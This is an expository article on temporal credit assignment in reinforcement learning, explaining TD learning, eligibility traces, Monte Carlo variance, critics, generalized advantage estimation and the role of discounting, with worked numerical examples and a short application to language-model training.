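# Temporal Credit Assignment: Linking AI Actions to Distant Consequences

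## What does it mean to credit an action with a later outcome?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome, so that a learner can repeat the good ones and avoid the bad. It arises wherever feedback is delayed. For example, a chess player might push the wrong pawn on move six with no immediate effect. The opponent slowly builds pressure on the weak square until the player's pieces are tied to its defence, and the player resigns on move forty-six. The only feedback on the player's forty-five moves is the loss. Blaming just the last few moves teaches the learner nothing useful, because the position was already hopeless, while blaming all forty-five equally teaches the learner to avoid many sound moves.

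The computer scientist Marvin Minsky posed the problem in 1961, while writing about programs that learn to play games. He observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and asked how a learning system could divide the credit among them. He thought equal shares would work only where the decisions were more or less independent of one another. In chess they are not, because the value of a queen sacrifice depends on the next move. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) collected six later restatements of Minsky's question and found that they broadly agree in words, but not on a formula.

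### Time, parts and teams

The word "temporal" distinguishes this problem from structural credit assignment. When a neural network picks a chess move, many numerical weights contribute to the choice, and structural credit assignment divides the credit among them. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, distinguishes structural credit, which goes to the internal components that produced an action, from temporal credit, which goes to the actions within a sequence. A learning system usually needs both. Tesauro described TD(λ), a rule for training networks, as a coupling of a temporal-difference method, which compares successive predictions to assign credit over time, with gradient descent, which assigns credit among the weights.

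When several agents act together, credit has to be divided among them as well as over time. After a football team wins, multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of working out which players earned the win, and temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which minutes of play led to it. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) showed that the two are closely related. A single agent acting over time can be treated as a team, with a different member responsible for each moment, and a familiar flaw in learning over many steps then reappears as a neglected flaw in the design of teams.

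### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most work on temporal credit belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, often zero) and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state. One complete run is an *episode*, or trajectory. The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the end of the episode. Many methods also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, which the example below leaves out.

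Suppose an agent starts in a room with a key and a door. Picking up the key gives a reward of −1 because it takes effort. With the key, the agent gets through the door 80% of the time and receives a reward of 10. Without the key, it gets through only if someone has left the door unlocked, which happens 10% of the time. The *action value*, Q, is the expected return after taking a particular action in a state. For taking the key it is −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7, and for leaving it, 0.1 × 10 = 1. The *state value*, V, is the expected return from the state before the agent chooses an action, so it depends on the policy. If the agent takes the key a quarter of the time, V = 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.5. The *advantage*, Q − V, is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice.

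| Action at the start | Share of the time | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 25% | 7 | +4.5 |
| Walk past | 75% | 1 | −1.5 |

In this world, the agent gets the highest return, 10, when it ignores the key and happens to find the door open. A successful episode with the key returns only 9, so a learner that copied its best episode would learn to leave the key on the floor. A learner has to average returns over many episodes to tell a sound decision from a lucky one, and it may never see enough episodes if they are long and rewards are rare.

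The scheme carries over to language models with little change. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the model itself. The reward comes at the end of the response, and developers get it in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, people state which responses they prefer, developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and its score serves as the reward. The other way is to use results that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. Zhang puts the average response of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, at about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, so a single reward for a right or wrong answer covers about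 23,000 actions. Several common training methods give every token in the response the same advantage, which is the equal division that Minsky doubted. Zhang considers this crude, though workable for shorter responses.

### What credit measures

Most working systems measure an action's credit by its Q-value or its advantage. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment more broadly, as the problem of learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They formalize a measure of credit as a function that takes a context (usually the state), an action and a goal, and quantifies the action's influence on the goal. The learner has to approximate this function from the episodes it has. Q and the advantage both fit this form, and the survey tabulates nine such measures in all.

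A small decision process shows why more than one measure of credit is useful. An agent makes a series of choices, each between two actions. At the first step, one action leads to a final reward of 1 and the other to 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. After the rewarded first action, every later action has a Q of 1, the same as the first, so Q gives full credit to actions that made no difference. The advantage of each later action is 0, because its alternative is equally good. Under a policy that picks each action with equal probability, the advantage of the rewarded first action is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. But once the agent has learned to always choose that action, V at the start is also 1 and the advantage falls to 0, even though the first choice still determines the reward.

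Whether this is a defect depends on what the credit is for. A credit of 0 is right for improving the policy, because nothing remains to improve, but wrong as an explanation of why the agent won. Pignatelli and colleagues want credit to also reflect how necessary an action was to the result. They argue that the best action changes from one task to the next while much of the underlying causal structure stays the same, so an agent that knows which actions lead to which outcomes has less to relearn.

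An action's influence also depends on the actions that follow it. Taking the key has a Q of 7 only because the agent then goes to the door. If the agent's policy is instead to wander off and never try the lock, the same action in the same state has a Q of −1. The same applies when a chess engine evaluates a sacrifice, which is a blunder unless the player can see the follow-up.

Proponents of the broad definition acknowledge that almost any function of the right form qualifies, so two methods can both "solve" credit assignment and still rank the same moves differently. Pignatelli and colleagues don't choose a best measure, but they describe a trade-off between how well a measure guides improvement and how easily an agent can learn it. Q is comparatively easy to learn because it records a correlation between actions and outcomes, but for the same reason it breaks easily when the environment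 changes. A causal measure would hold up better, but causes are hard to infer from associations alone. Zhang similarly objects that language-model research often uses "credit" for both predictive value and causal contribution. It therefore helps to check which quantity a method estimates when a paper claims that it improves credit assignment.

### Three sources of difficulty

The obvious difficulty is delay, and Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two versions of it. In one, the early action helps only if the right later actions follow, as with the key and the door. In the other, the later actions are irrelevant and the result takes a long time to appear, so the learner has to ignore everything in between. Most methods rely on recency, which is misleading in both cases. For example, the steps just before the door opens look like the cause.

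*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) measures the delay as a credit assignment length, the smallest number of steps after which the best action has, on average, earned more than every worse alternative. In the example above, taking the key is behind (−1 against 0) until the step at which the door opens. If the reward comes only at the end of an episode of T steps, the length is T. Steps have no fixed relation to calendar time. A program can play a forty-move game in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a single piece of medical advice was right.

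An action has low influence when it barely affects the outcome. This is a separate difficulty from delay, though Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the two. In a game that is mostly dice, one choice might win 51% of the time and the other 50%. Even if the result comes immediately, the learner needs roughly 20,000 games with each choice before the gap reaches two standard errors. Low influence is also common when almost no attempt reaches the goal. A beginner guessing the code to a four-digit lock at random succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, and getting the first digit right raises the chance only to one in 1,000. Nearly every attempt ends in the same failure, so the learner gets very little information from it.

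The survey's formal measure for this compares two forecasts of the return, one made with knowledge of the action and one without, and averages the divergence between them over the situations a policy encounters. If the average stays below some small number ε even for the policy that makes it largest, the task is "ε-information sparse". The dice game qualifies for a modest ε. The lock fits less well, because once a policy has three digits right, its choice of the last digit is highly informative about the return. Since the measure is based on the most informative policy, an untrained policy can get far less information than the measure suggests.

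The last difficulty is that many routes can lead to the same result. Pignatelli and colleagues call this the breadth of a problem. They write of "dilution of credit" because no single decision is necessary when many paths succeed and none of them passes through a bottleneck. For example, a walker who has to go five blocks east and five blocks north has 252 shortest routes. They acknowledge that breadth is often harmless to an agent that only has to succeed. But common algorithms stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, so their estimates for the routes they never tried stay poor. The advantage compares an action with its alternatives, so it inherits the error. A walker who learned this way would have only poor estimates for choosing another route if the usual street were closed.

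### Exploration and memory

In a key-and-door task, an agent that never picks up the key may be bad at credit assignment, or it may never have seen the door open. Exploration means finding useful experience, and credit assignment means learning from it. The first success happens by accident, and until then there is no success to credit. If the agent still ignores the key after that success is in its data, it has a credit assignment problem.

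In practice, researchers seldom separate exploration from credit assignment so cleanly. Pignatelli and colleagues point to studies in which standard algorithms had a few successes in their data but failed to build on them, and in which replaying those successes more often helped a great deal. That suggests that exploration had produced enough successes and credit assignment was the bottleneck. Nobody has established how few successes should be enough, so the diagnosis remains a matter of judgement. All else being equal, a method is better if it can learn from a smaller share of successes.

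Memory is easier to separate from credit assignment, at least in a laboratory. Memory uses a past observation to make a present choice, while credit assignment connects a present choice to a future reward. Ni and colleagues built two mazes that are otherwise nearly identical. In the passive maze, a sign at the start shows the agent which way the goal lies, and the agent has to walk down a long corridor and turn the right way at the end. Each step behind schedule brings a small immediate penalty, so the agent never has to assign credit across more than one step, but it has to remember the sign for the whole walk. In the active maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point. The agent has to begin by stepping away from the goal, and that step is rewarded only at the final turn.

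Ni and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of network: transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. In the passive maze, the transformers succeeded at lengths up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, where the sign is one step further back, both kinds failed at 250. Poor memory cannot explain the transformers' failure, because they succeeded in much longer passive mazes. Ni and colleagues argue that poor exploration cannot explain it either, because the agents did reach the junction. Transformers did better than LSTMs in active mazes of around 100 steps, and adding layers helped at that range, but four layers did no better than two, and the transformers still failed in the long mazes. These were small networks trained from scratch on toy tasks, so the result cannot be used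 to predict how a large pretrained model would do. It does show that an agent can be able to remember the relevant fact for the whole episode and still not learn that it was worth going to look for.

A task can also require credit assignment over a long span without requiring a long memory. In the umbrella task, on which Pignatelli and colleagues partly modelled their one-decision process, the agent decides at the start whether to carry an umbrella and learns only at the end of the episode whether that was wise. Ni and colleagues relate the distance between the decision and its outcome to the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, in which each update carries information about reward back by one step. The credit assignment length is the number of such updates needed before the agent rates the right first action highest.

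## How do standard learning methods carry a late reward back to an early action?

A Monte Carlo learner waits for the outcome and then corrects all its earlier predictions. A temporal-difference (TD) learner corrects each prediction as soon as it makes the next one, using the change between the two. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecaster puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a Monte Carlo learner waits until Saturday and then moves both forecasts toward what happened. A TD learner raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in, because Tuesday's rests on more information.

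Both methods keep an estimate V(s) for each state and move it part of the way toward a target. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far. In Monte Carlo learning the target is the return that the agent actually received:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [Gₜ − V(sₜ)], where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that follows the action in state sₜ, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the worked examples below. One-step TD learning replaces everything after the first reward with the current estimate for the next state:

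V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The quantity δₜ is the *TD error*. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. It works even though V(sₜ₊₁) may be as wrong as V(sₜ), because each update also uses some real reward. Pignatelli and colleagues note that if a learner could apply the average form of this update to every state at once, each pass would shrink the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The same updates work for action values, with state-action pairs in place of states.

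Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used this idea before it had a name, adjusting its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of the next one. Richard Sutton studied such methods in his doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and his 1988 paper treated them purely as prediction methods, apart from the larger systems that had used them. According to Sutton, nobody had yet proved that any TD method converges to correct predictions. He proved it for one-step TD with linear predictions, in processes that always end, provided that the learning rate is small enough and the states' descriptions are linearly independent. The predictions converge in expected value, so individual runs still fluctuate.

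### Between one step and the whole episode

A learner can also wait for some of the rewards and bootstrap after that. The *n-step return* adds up n real rewards and then uses an estimate for the rest:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the one-step TD target, and with n equal to the episode length it is the Monte Carlo return. Sutton's TD(λ) in effect averages over all values of n, with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

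Computed directly, that average would require waiting for the end of the episode. *Eligibility traces* give nearly the same result without the wait. The learner keeps a number e(s) for each state, which records how recently and how often the agent has been there. At every step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then updates every state with the same TD error:

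V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s)

A surprise at step 30 therefore corrects the estimate for step 30 in full, while the correction is scaled by λ for step 29, by λ² for step 28, and so on. Sutton showed that with linear predictions and λ = 1, the total change over an episode exactly matches that of the wait-and-see method. For episodes of up to M steps, the incremental version can often run with 1/M of the memory and peak computing speed. A common variant resets the current state's trace to 1 instead of adding 1, so that repeated visits do not build up.

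### A chain with one reward at the end

Suppose an agent walks through 50 states in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last. The correct value of every state is 1, and all the estimates start at 0. In the first episode, the TD error is zero until the final step, so one-step TD changes only the estimate for state 50. In the second episode, V(50) is above 0, so the move from state 49 to state 50 produces a small TD error, and the estimate for state 49 changes. The information moves back one state per episode and reaches state 1 in the fiftieth.

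The table shows when each method first changes the estimate for state 1, and by how much, if α = 0.1.

| Method | First change to state 1 | Size of that change |
|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | Episode 50 | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 10-step returns | Episode 5 | 0.00001 |
| Traces with λ = 0.9 | Episode 1 | 0.0006 |
| Monte Carlo | Episode 1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0.9, the trace of state 1 has shrunk to 0.9⁴⁹ by the time the reward arrives, so state 1 receives about 0.6% of the correction that state 50 receives. With λ = 0.99, the share rises to 61%, but it falls to about 0.004% if the chain has 1,000 states.

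Sutton pointed out that a learner can store the episode and work through it backwards. It updates the last state from the reward, then the state before it from the last state's new value, and so on, so a single pass carries the reward to the beginning. The learner can no longer update during the episode, but this matters little when it learns from a stored database. Working backwards removes the wait of 50 episodes, but each step still passes on only the fraction α of a change, unless the learner sets α close to 1 and gives up averaging.

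### The noise of later decisions

Monte Carlo learning looks better in every way on the chain only because nothing there is random. In most tasks, the return after an action also depends on everything that happens later, and Monte Carlo learning includes all of those effects in its estimate of the action's value.

Suppose an early action adds exactly 1 to the return, and 100 later decisions, independent of the action and of one another, each add random variation with a variance of 1. The return then has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. To find out whether the action helps, the learner compares the average return of n episodes with the action to the average of n episodes without it. The difference between the averages has a variance of 200/n. For an effect of 1 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.5, so 200/n has to fall to 0.25, which takes 800 episodes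 per option. With 10,000 later decisions, the learner needs 80,000 episodes per option, even though the action still adds 1 to the return.

A fixed learning rate also limits how precise an estimate can become. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced a method for moving late rewards to earlier steps, analyzes an estimate that moves a fraction α of the way toward each new sample. If the samples have variance σ², the variance of the estimate settles at σ²α/(2 − α). With σ² = 100 and α = 0.1, that is about 5.3. The difference between two such estimates then has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so noise hides an effect of 1 no matter how many episodes the learner sees. For that effect to equal two standard errors, α must be about 0.0025, and the learner then needs about 280 episodes to halve the error in its starting guess.

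One-step TD avoids most of this noise. Arjona-Medina and colleagues split the variance of the return after an action into three parts: the randomness of the immediate reward, the randomness of the next state and action, and the average variance of everything after that. Monte Carlo targets include all three, but TD targets leave out the last because the learner treats its estimate for the next state as a fixed number during the update. This creates a bias-variance trade-off, because TD targets are wrong by the average error in that estimate, while Monte Carlo targets are noisier but right on average.

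Sutton gave an example of why the exchange can be worthwhile. A player knows from long experience that one position loses 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. Monte Carlo learning counts the unfamiliar position as a win, while TD learning rates it as another bad position, which is almost certainly right. If the player had lost, as was more likely, TD learning would still have done better, because it would have treated the position as a 90% chance of losing instead of a certain loss. The estimate for the bad position is more reliable than the outcome of this game because it is based on many earlier games.

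The same example shows how TD learning goes wrong. Suppose the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the unfamiliar one, perhaps because the description of the position leaves out some advantage. One-step TD then keeps marking the unfamiliar position as bad, however often it wins. Bootstrapping assumes that the next state contains everything relevant about how the agent got there, and Monte Carlo learning does not need this assumption.

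Sutton also tested the trade-off on a random walk. The walker starts in the middle of five places in a row and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end, after nine steps on average. For each place, the learner predicts the probability that the walker will leave on the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ. When he presented each set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1 the largest. This surprised people at the time, because the λ = 1 rule provably fits the observed outcomes best. But the outcomes of only ten walks depend heavily on chance, and a rule that fits them closely also fits the chance variation. One-step TD (λ = 0) converges to the predictions implied by the most likely model of the process behind the walks.

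When each set was available only once, the best λ was about 0.3, and λ = 1 was again the worst. Sutton attributed the shift to one-step TD moving information back too slowly for a single pass, as on the chain. These walks are short and very noisy, which favours a low λ, but a longer delay would favour a higher one.

### What a longer delay does to each method

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved a result about each side of the trade-off. For TD learning, they conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay in steps. Their theorem assumes that all estimates start at 0, that the only reward comes at the end, and that α is below 1. A state i steps before the last is then first updated at least i episodes after the last state, and that update is α to the power i + 1, times the reward. For state 1 of the chain, with α = 0.1, this is the 10⁻⁵⁰ in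 the table. Eligibility traces carry the reward back in the first episode, but they multiply it by γλ for every step, so it still shrinks exponentially for any λ below 1.

The theorem gives the size of the first update, and a tiny first update does not necessarily mean slow learning. On the 50-state chain with α = 0.1, later updates are far larger than the first, because by then the states further along have learned their values. A short calculation shows that the estimate for state 1 reaches half its correct value after about 500 episodes and 95% after about 620. In general, the number of episodes needed to reach half the correct value is roughly the number of states divided by α, so it grows in proportion to the delay rather than exponentially.

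Arjona-Medina and colleagues exclude this case. They say their result concerns agents whose paths vary, because the environment is random or the agent explores, and that a fixed path with a fixed learning rate behaves differently. When paths vary, information moves back only through states the agent happens to revisit, so it moves more slowly, but their proof does not show how many updates such an agent needs in total.

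One learning-rate schedule does make learning exponentially slow, even on the fixed chain. If the learner uses a rate of 1 for its first update of a state, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, each estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far. This is a natural way to average out noise, but the early targets were all 0, and they never drop out of the average. State 1 of a ten-state chain then takes roughly 9,000 episodes to reach half its correct value, and state 1 of the 50-state chain takes more than 10²¹. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Q-learning, the version of TD learning that bootstraps from the best available next action, is exponentially slow under this schedule. In practice, the learning rate has to be high enough for the influence of old targets to fade and low enough to average out noise, and a long delay makes that harder.

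They also prove that in Monte Carlo learning, a random reward late in the episode adds variance to the estimate for every earlier state from which the agent can reach it, and that the number of such states can grow exponentially with the delay. They treat the same situation at different times as different states, and assume that the links between states are random and that only one late state is noisy. If each state has on average c possible predecessors, noise at one state affects about c states one step earlier, c² two steps earlier, and so on.

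The exponential growth stops once there are no new states to affect. With three predecessors per state and 10,000 possible states at each step, noise at one state reaches several thousand states within eight steps, and each further step adds at most 10,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that growth is exponential for short delays and linear for long ones. Their theorem covers the number of estimates affected, not how much the noise affects each one. A state from which the agent has a 1% chance of reaching the noisy reward takes on about 1% of that reward's variance. Without discounting, distance alone doesn't weaken the noise. If every path leads to the noisy reward, its full variance reaches the first action, as in the example with 100 later decisions.

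### Baselines and learned critics

So far the learner has only estimated values. Many modern systems also adjust the policy directly, by *policy gradient*: after an episode, the learner changes the network's weights θ so as to make each action more or less probable, in proportion to a credit Âₜ:

θ ← θ + αÂₜ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The simplest credit is the raw return. In the key-and-door example from the previous section, walking past the key returns 0 or 10, so raw returns never directly discourage it, although it is the worse choice. A *baseline*, usually an estimate of V(sₜ), is a number the learner subtracts from the return so that only better-than-usual results encourage an action. Any baseline that depends only on what came before the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the action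 probabilities add up to 1, so credit that is the same for every action cancels out on average.

A baseline removes the part of the return that the learner could have predicted before it acted. It does not reduce the noise from later decisions, so in the example with 100 later decisions, the comparison still takes 800 episodes per option. To reduce that noise, the learner needs a *critic*, a learned value function that it uses both as a baseline and in place of later rewards. If the learner bootstraps after ten decisions and the critic's estimate at that point already reflects the action's effect, the variance falls from 100 to about 10 and the comparison takes about 80 episodes per option.

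With an accurate critic, the learner can credit an early action as soon as the agent takes it, before the final outcome is known. In the key-and-door example, V is 2.5 at the start and 0.8 × 10 = 8 once the agent has the key. The TD error for taking the key is −1 + 8 − 2.5 = 4.5, which is exactly the action's advantage. At the door, the TD error is +2 if the door opens and −8 if it does not, which averages to 0. Monte Carlo credit with a baseline includes this random error at the door, so the credit for taking the key is 6.5 in a successful episode and −3.5 in a failed one.

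Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two kinds of credit in the same way that TD(λ) combines n-step returns. Their estimator, GAE, is a sum of TD errors in which later ones count for less:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, the credit is the TD error alone. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the return minus the baseline V(sₜ). If the agent goes straight from the key to the door, λ = 0.9 gives the key a credit of 4.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.3 after a success and 4.5 − 0.9 × 8 = −2.7 after a failure.

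It makes sense to accept some of this noise because critics are often wrong. Suppose an untrained critic rates every state in the example at 1. The TD error is then −1 for taking the key and 0 for walking past, so a learner with λ = 0 moves away from the key, and more episodes reinforce the mistake until the critic improves. With λ = 1, the same critic does little harm because the average credit is +6 for taking the key and 0 for walking past. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as a more serious problem than variance because more data reduces variance, but a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

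They tested the estimator on balancing a simulated pole and on teaching simulated robots to walk on two or four legs or to stand up. Intermediate values of λ, between about 0.9 and 0.99, usually worked best. The best range was 0.92 to 0.99 for the pole, over 21 runs per setting, and 0.96 to 0.99 for the two-legged walker, over nine runs per setting. For standing up, 0.96 did no better than 1, though using a critic helped in every case. They found that λ = 0 gave too much bias, but acknowledged that other groups had made one-step methods work on tasks with fewer dimensions.

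These experiments provide little evidence about very late rewards, because the walking robots received a reward for forward speed every hundredth of a second. The weights in GAE become small after about 1/(1 − γλ) steps. At the settings that worked best for the two-legged walker, this is between 20 and 67 steps, or less than 0.7 seconds in episodes of up to 20 seconds. Later consequences affected an action's credit mainly through the critic. If the only reward came at the end of a 2,000-step episode, the first action would receive about two billionths of the final TD error, even with λ = 0.99 and no discounting.

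The critic therefore has to learn the long-range connection itself, and which of the delay results applies depends on how it learns. Schulman and colleagues trained theirs by fitting a neural network to the complete observed returns. Every state in the episode gets a target at once, so the reward doesn't have to move back one step at a time as in one-step TD, but the targets have all the noise of Monte Carlo learning. The network reduces this noise by pooling similar states, so an agent can learn the value of holding a key from every episode in which it held one, whatever it did before. Pooling helps much less when each long episode passes through states unlike any seen before. Some developers of language models drop the critic for long responses and keep only a baseline, so the credit for each token still includes the noise from every later token.

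## What does discounting do to distant consequences?

For each step of delay, a learner multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a reward k steps away has a weight of γᵏ. The worked examples so far set γ to 1, which gives every reward full weight. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ below 1, its return is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is also the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps ahead the learner looks. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. When γ is close to 1, a reward one horizon away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one five horizons away keeps less than 1%.

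A small change in γ can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose one plan earns 10 points at step 100 and another earns 30 points at step 250. At γ = 0.99, the first plan is worth 3.7 and the second 2.4, so the agent takes the smaller, earlier reward. At γ = 0.999, they are worth 9.0 and 23.4, so the agent chooses the second plan. The preference switches at about γ = 0.9927, because at that value 150 extra steps of delay cut a reward's weight to a third.

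### Two jobs for one number

Sometimes the discount is part of what the designer wants. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) treats γ as the probability that the agent survives each step. An agent that counts all rewards equally but has a 1% chance of dying at every step has the same expected return as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99. The effective horizon of 100 steps is the mortal agent's life expectancy. If the agent faces no such risk and nobody minds waiting, γ = 0.99 misstates the problem, and the agent that takes 10 points instead of 30 has made a mistake.

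Developers also set γ below 1 because this makes values easier to estimate. It keeps the return finite in a task that never ends, and it guarantees that a full pass of average TD updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. The largest error therefore at least halves within 69 passes at γ = 0.99 and within 693 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink with each pass, although estimates can still converge if every episode ends.

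Discounting reduces noise too. In the earlier example with 10,000 later decisions, each adding a variance of 1, a Monte Carlo learner needed 80,000 episodes per option to detect an effect of 1. If each decision affects the reward at its own step, γ = 0.99 limits the total variance to about 50, however long the episode. The learner then needs only about 400 episodes per option if the action's benefit arrives immediately. If the benefit arrives 10,000 steps later, discounting shrinks it to about 10⁻⁴⁴, far below the noise that remains.

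### Steps are not calendar time

The discount applies per step, so how much it shrinks a consequence hours or months away depends on how often the agent acts. The table assumes one action a minute.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward a day away | Weight of a reward a year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.0000005 | effectively 0 |
| 0.999 | 17 hours | 0.24 | effectively 0 |
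| 0.9999 | 7 days | 0.87 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.9999987 | 17 months | nearly 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year, so to give half weight to a consequence a year away, it needs 1 − γ to be about 1.3 in a million. An agent that acts once a second needs about 2 in 100 million. For the once-a-minute agent, the theory of TD learning guarantees only that the largest error will halve after 525,600 passes. This is a worst case, and learning may be much faster, but discounting no longer does much to stabilize it.

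### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

A learner with little data may find a better policy by planning with a lower γ, even when the policy is judged by a higher one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses two discounts. The *evaluation discount* is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is, while the *guidance discount* is a setting that the planner can choose freely. The planner estimates from data how likely each action is to lead to each state, then finds the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact.

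"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" explains that a lower guidance discount, γ, helps by protecting against overfitting. The argument rests on how many policies could be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, ties aside, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The set can only grow as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, so errors in the estimated model can lead the planner to many more wrong policies.

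Jiang and colleagues also derived a bound on the loss from planning with guidance discount γ instead of knowing the true model and using γ_eval:

loss ≤ R_max(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] √[log(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, and n is the number of samples for each action in each state. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is therefore usually an intermediate value, and it rises as data accumulate. However, the bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the first term alone is 90, while the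 most any policy can lose is 100.

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions each, and set the evaluation discount to 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions. The best guidance discount rose with the amount of data but on average stayed far below 0.99. In RockSample, a larger planning benchmark, they varied how many steps ahead the planner searched, and again an intermediate depth worked best. That depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

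These random tasks favour short horizons. Each action leads more or less at random to one of five states out of ten, so the effect of a decision fades within a few steps and a planner loses little by ignoring the distant future. In a task where a key opens a door 200 steps later, the same low γ would give the planner almost no reason to pick up the key. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, planning on part of the data and scoring the policy on the rest with the evaluation discount. In their random tasks, this came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size. They warn that a small held-out sample gives biased scores and may make a short-sighted policy look good.

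### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

In a continuing task, one with no natural end, the learner can maximize the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) recommends this and illustrates it with a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. Suppose each route returns to the start after five steps, and one gives the 1 on its first step while the other gives the 2 on its last. The averages are 0.2 and 0.4 per step, so the delayed reward is better, and an average-reward agent chooses it. A discounting agent chooses it only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.84.

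But a one-time gain or loss has no effect on average reward. A loss of 1,000 points in the first hour, averaged over endless later steps, comes to zero. *Blackwell optimality*, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, avoids this problem. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy has the highest possible average reward and also avoids needless one-time losses, because they still lower the discounted total when γ is just below 1.

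For any finite task, there is a critical discount factor above which the optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. It is about 0.9927 in the choice between 10 and 30 points, but in general it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the learner does not know beforehand. Choosing a very high γ is not a safe solution either, because most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, according to Naik and colleagues. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), a very high γ works best when the gap in value between the best action and the others is large. Long delays can make this gap very small. If both rewards in the 10-or-30 example came 1,000 steps later, the difference at γ = 0.99 would fall from 1.2 to about 0.00005, which is easy to lose in a neural network's error.

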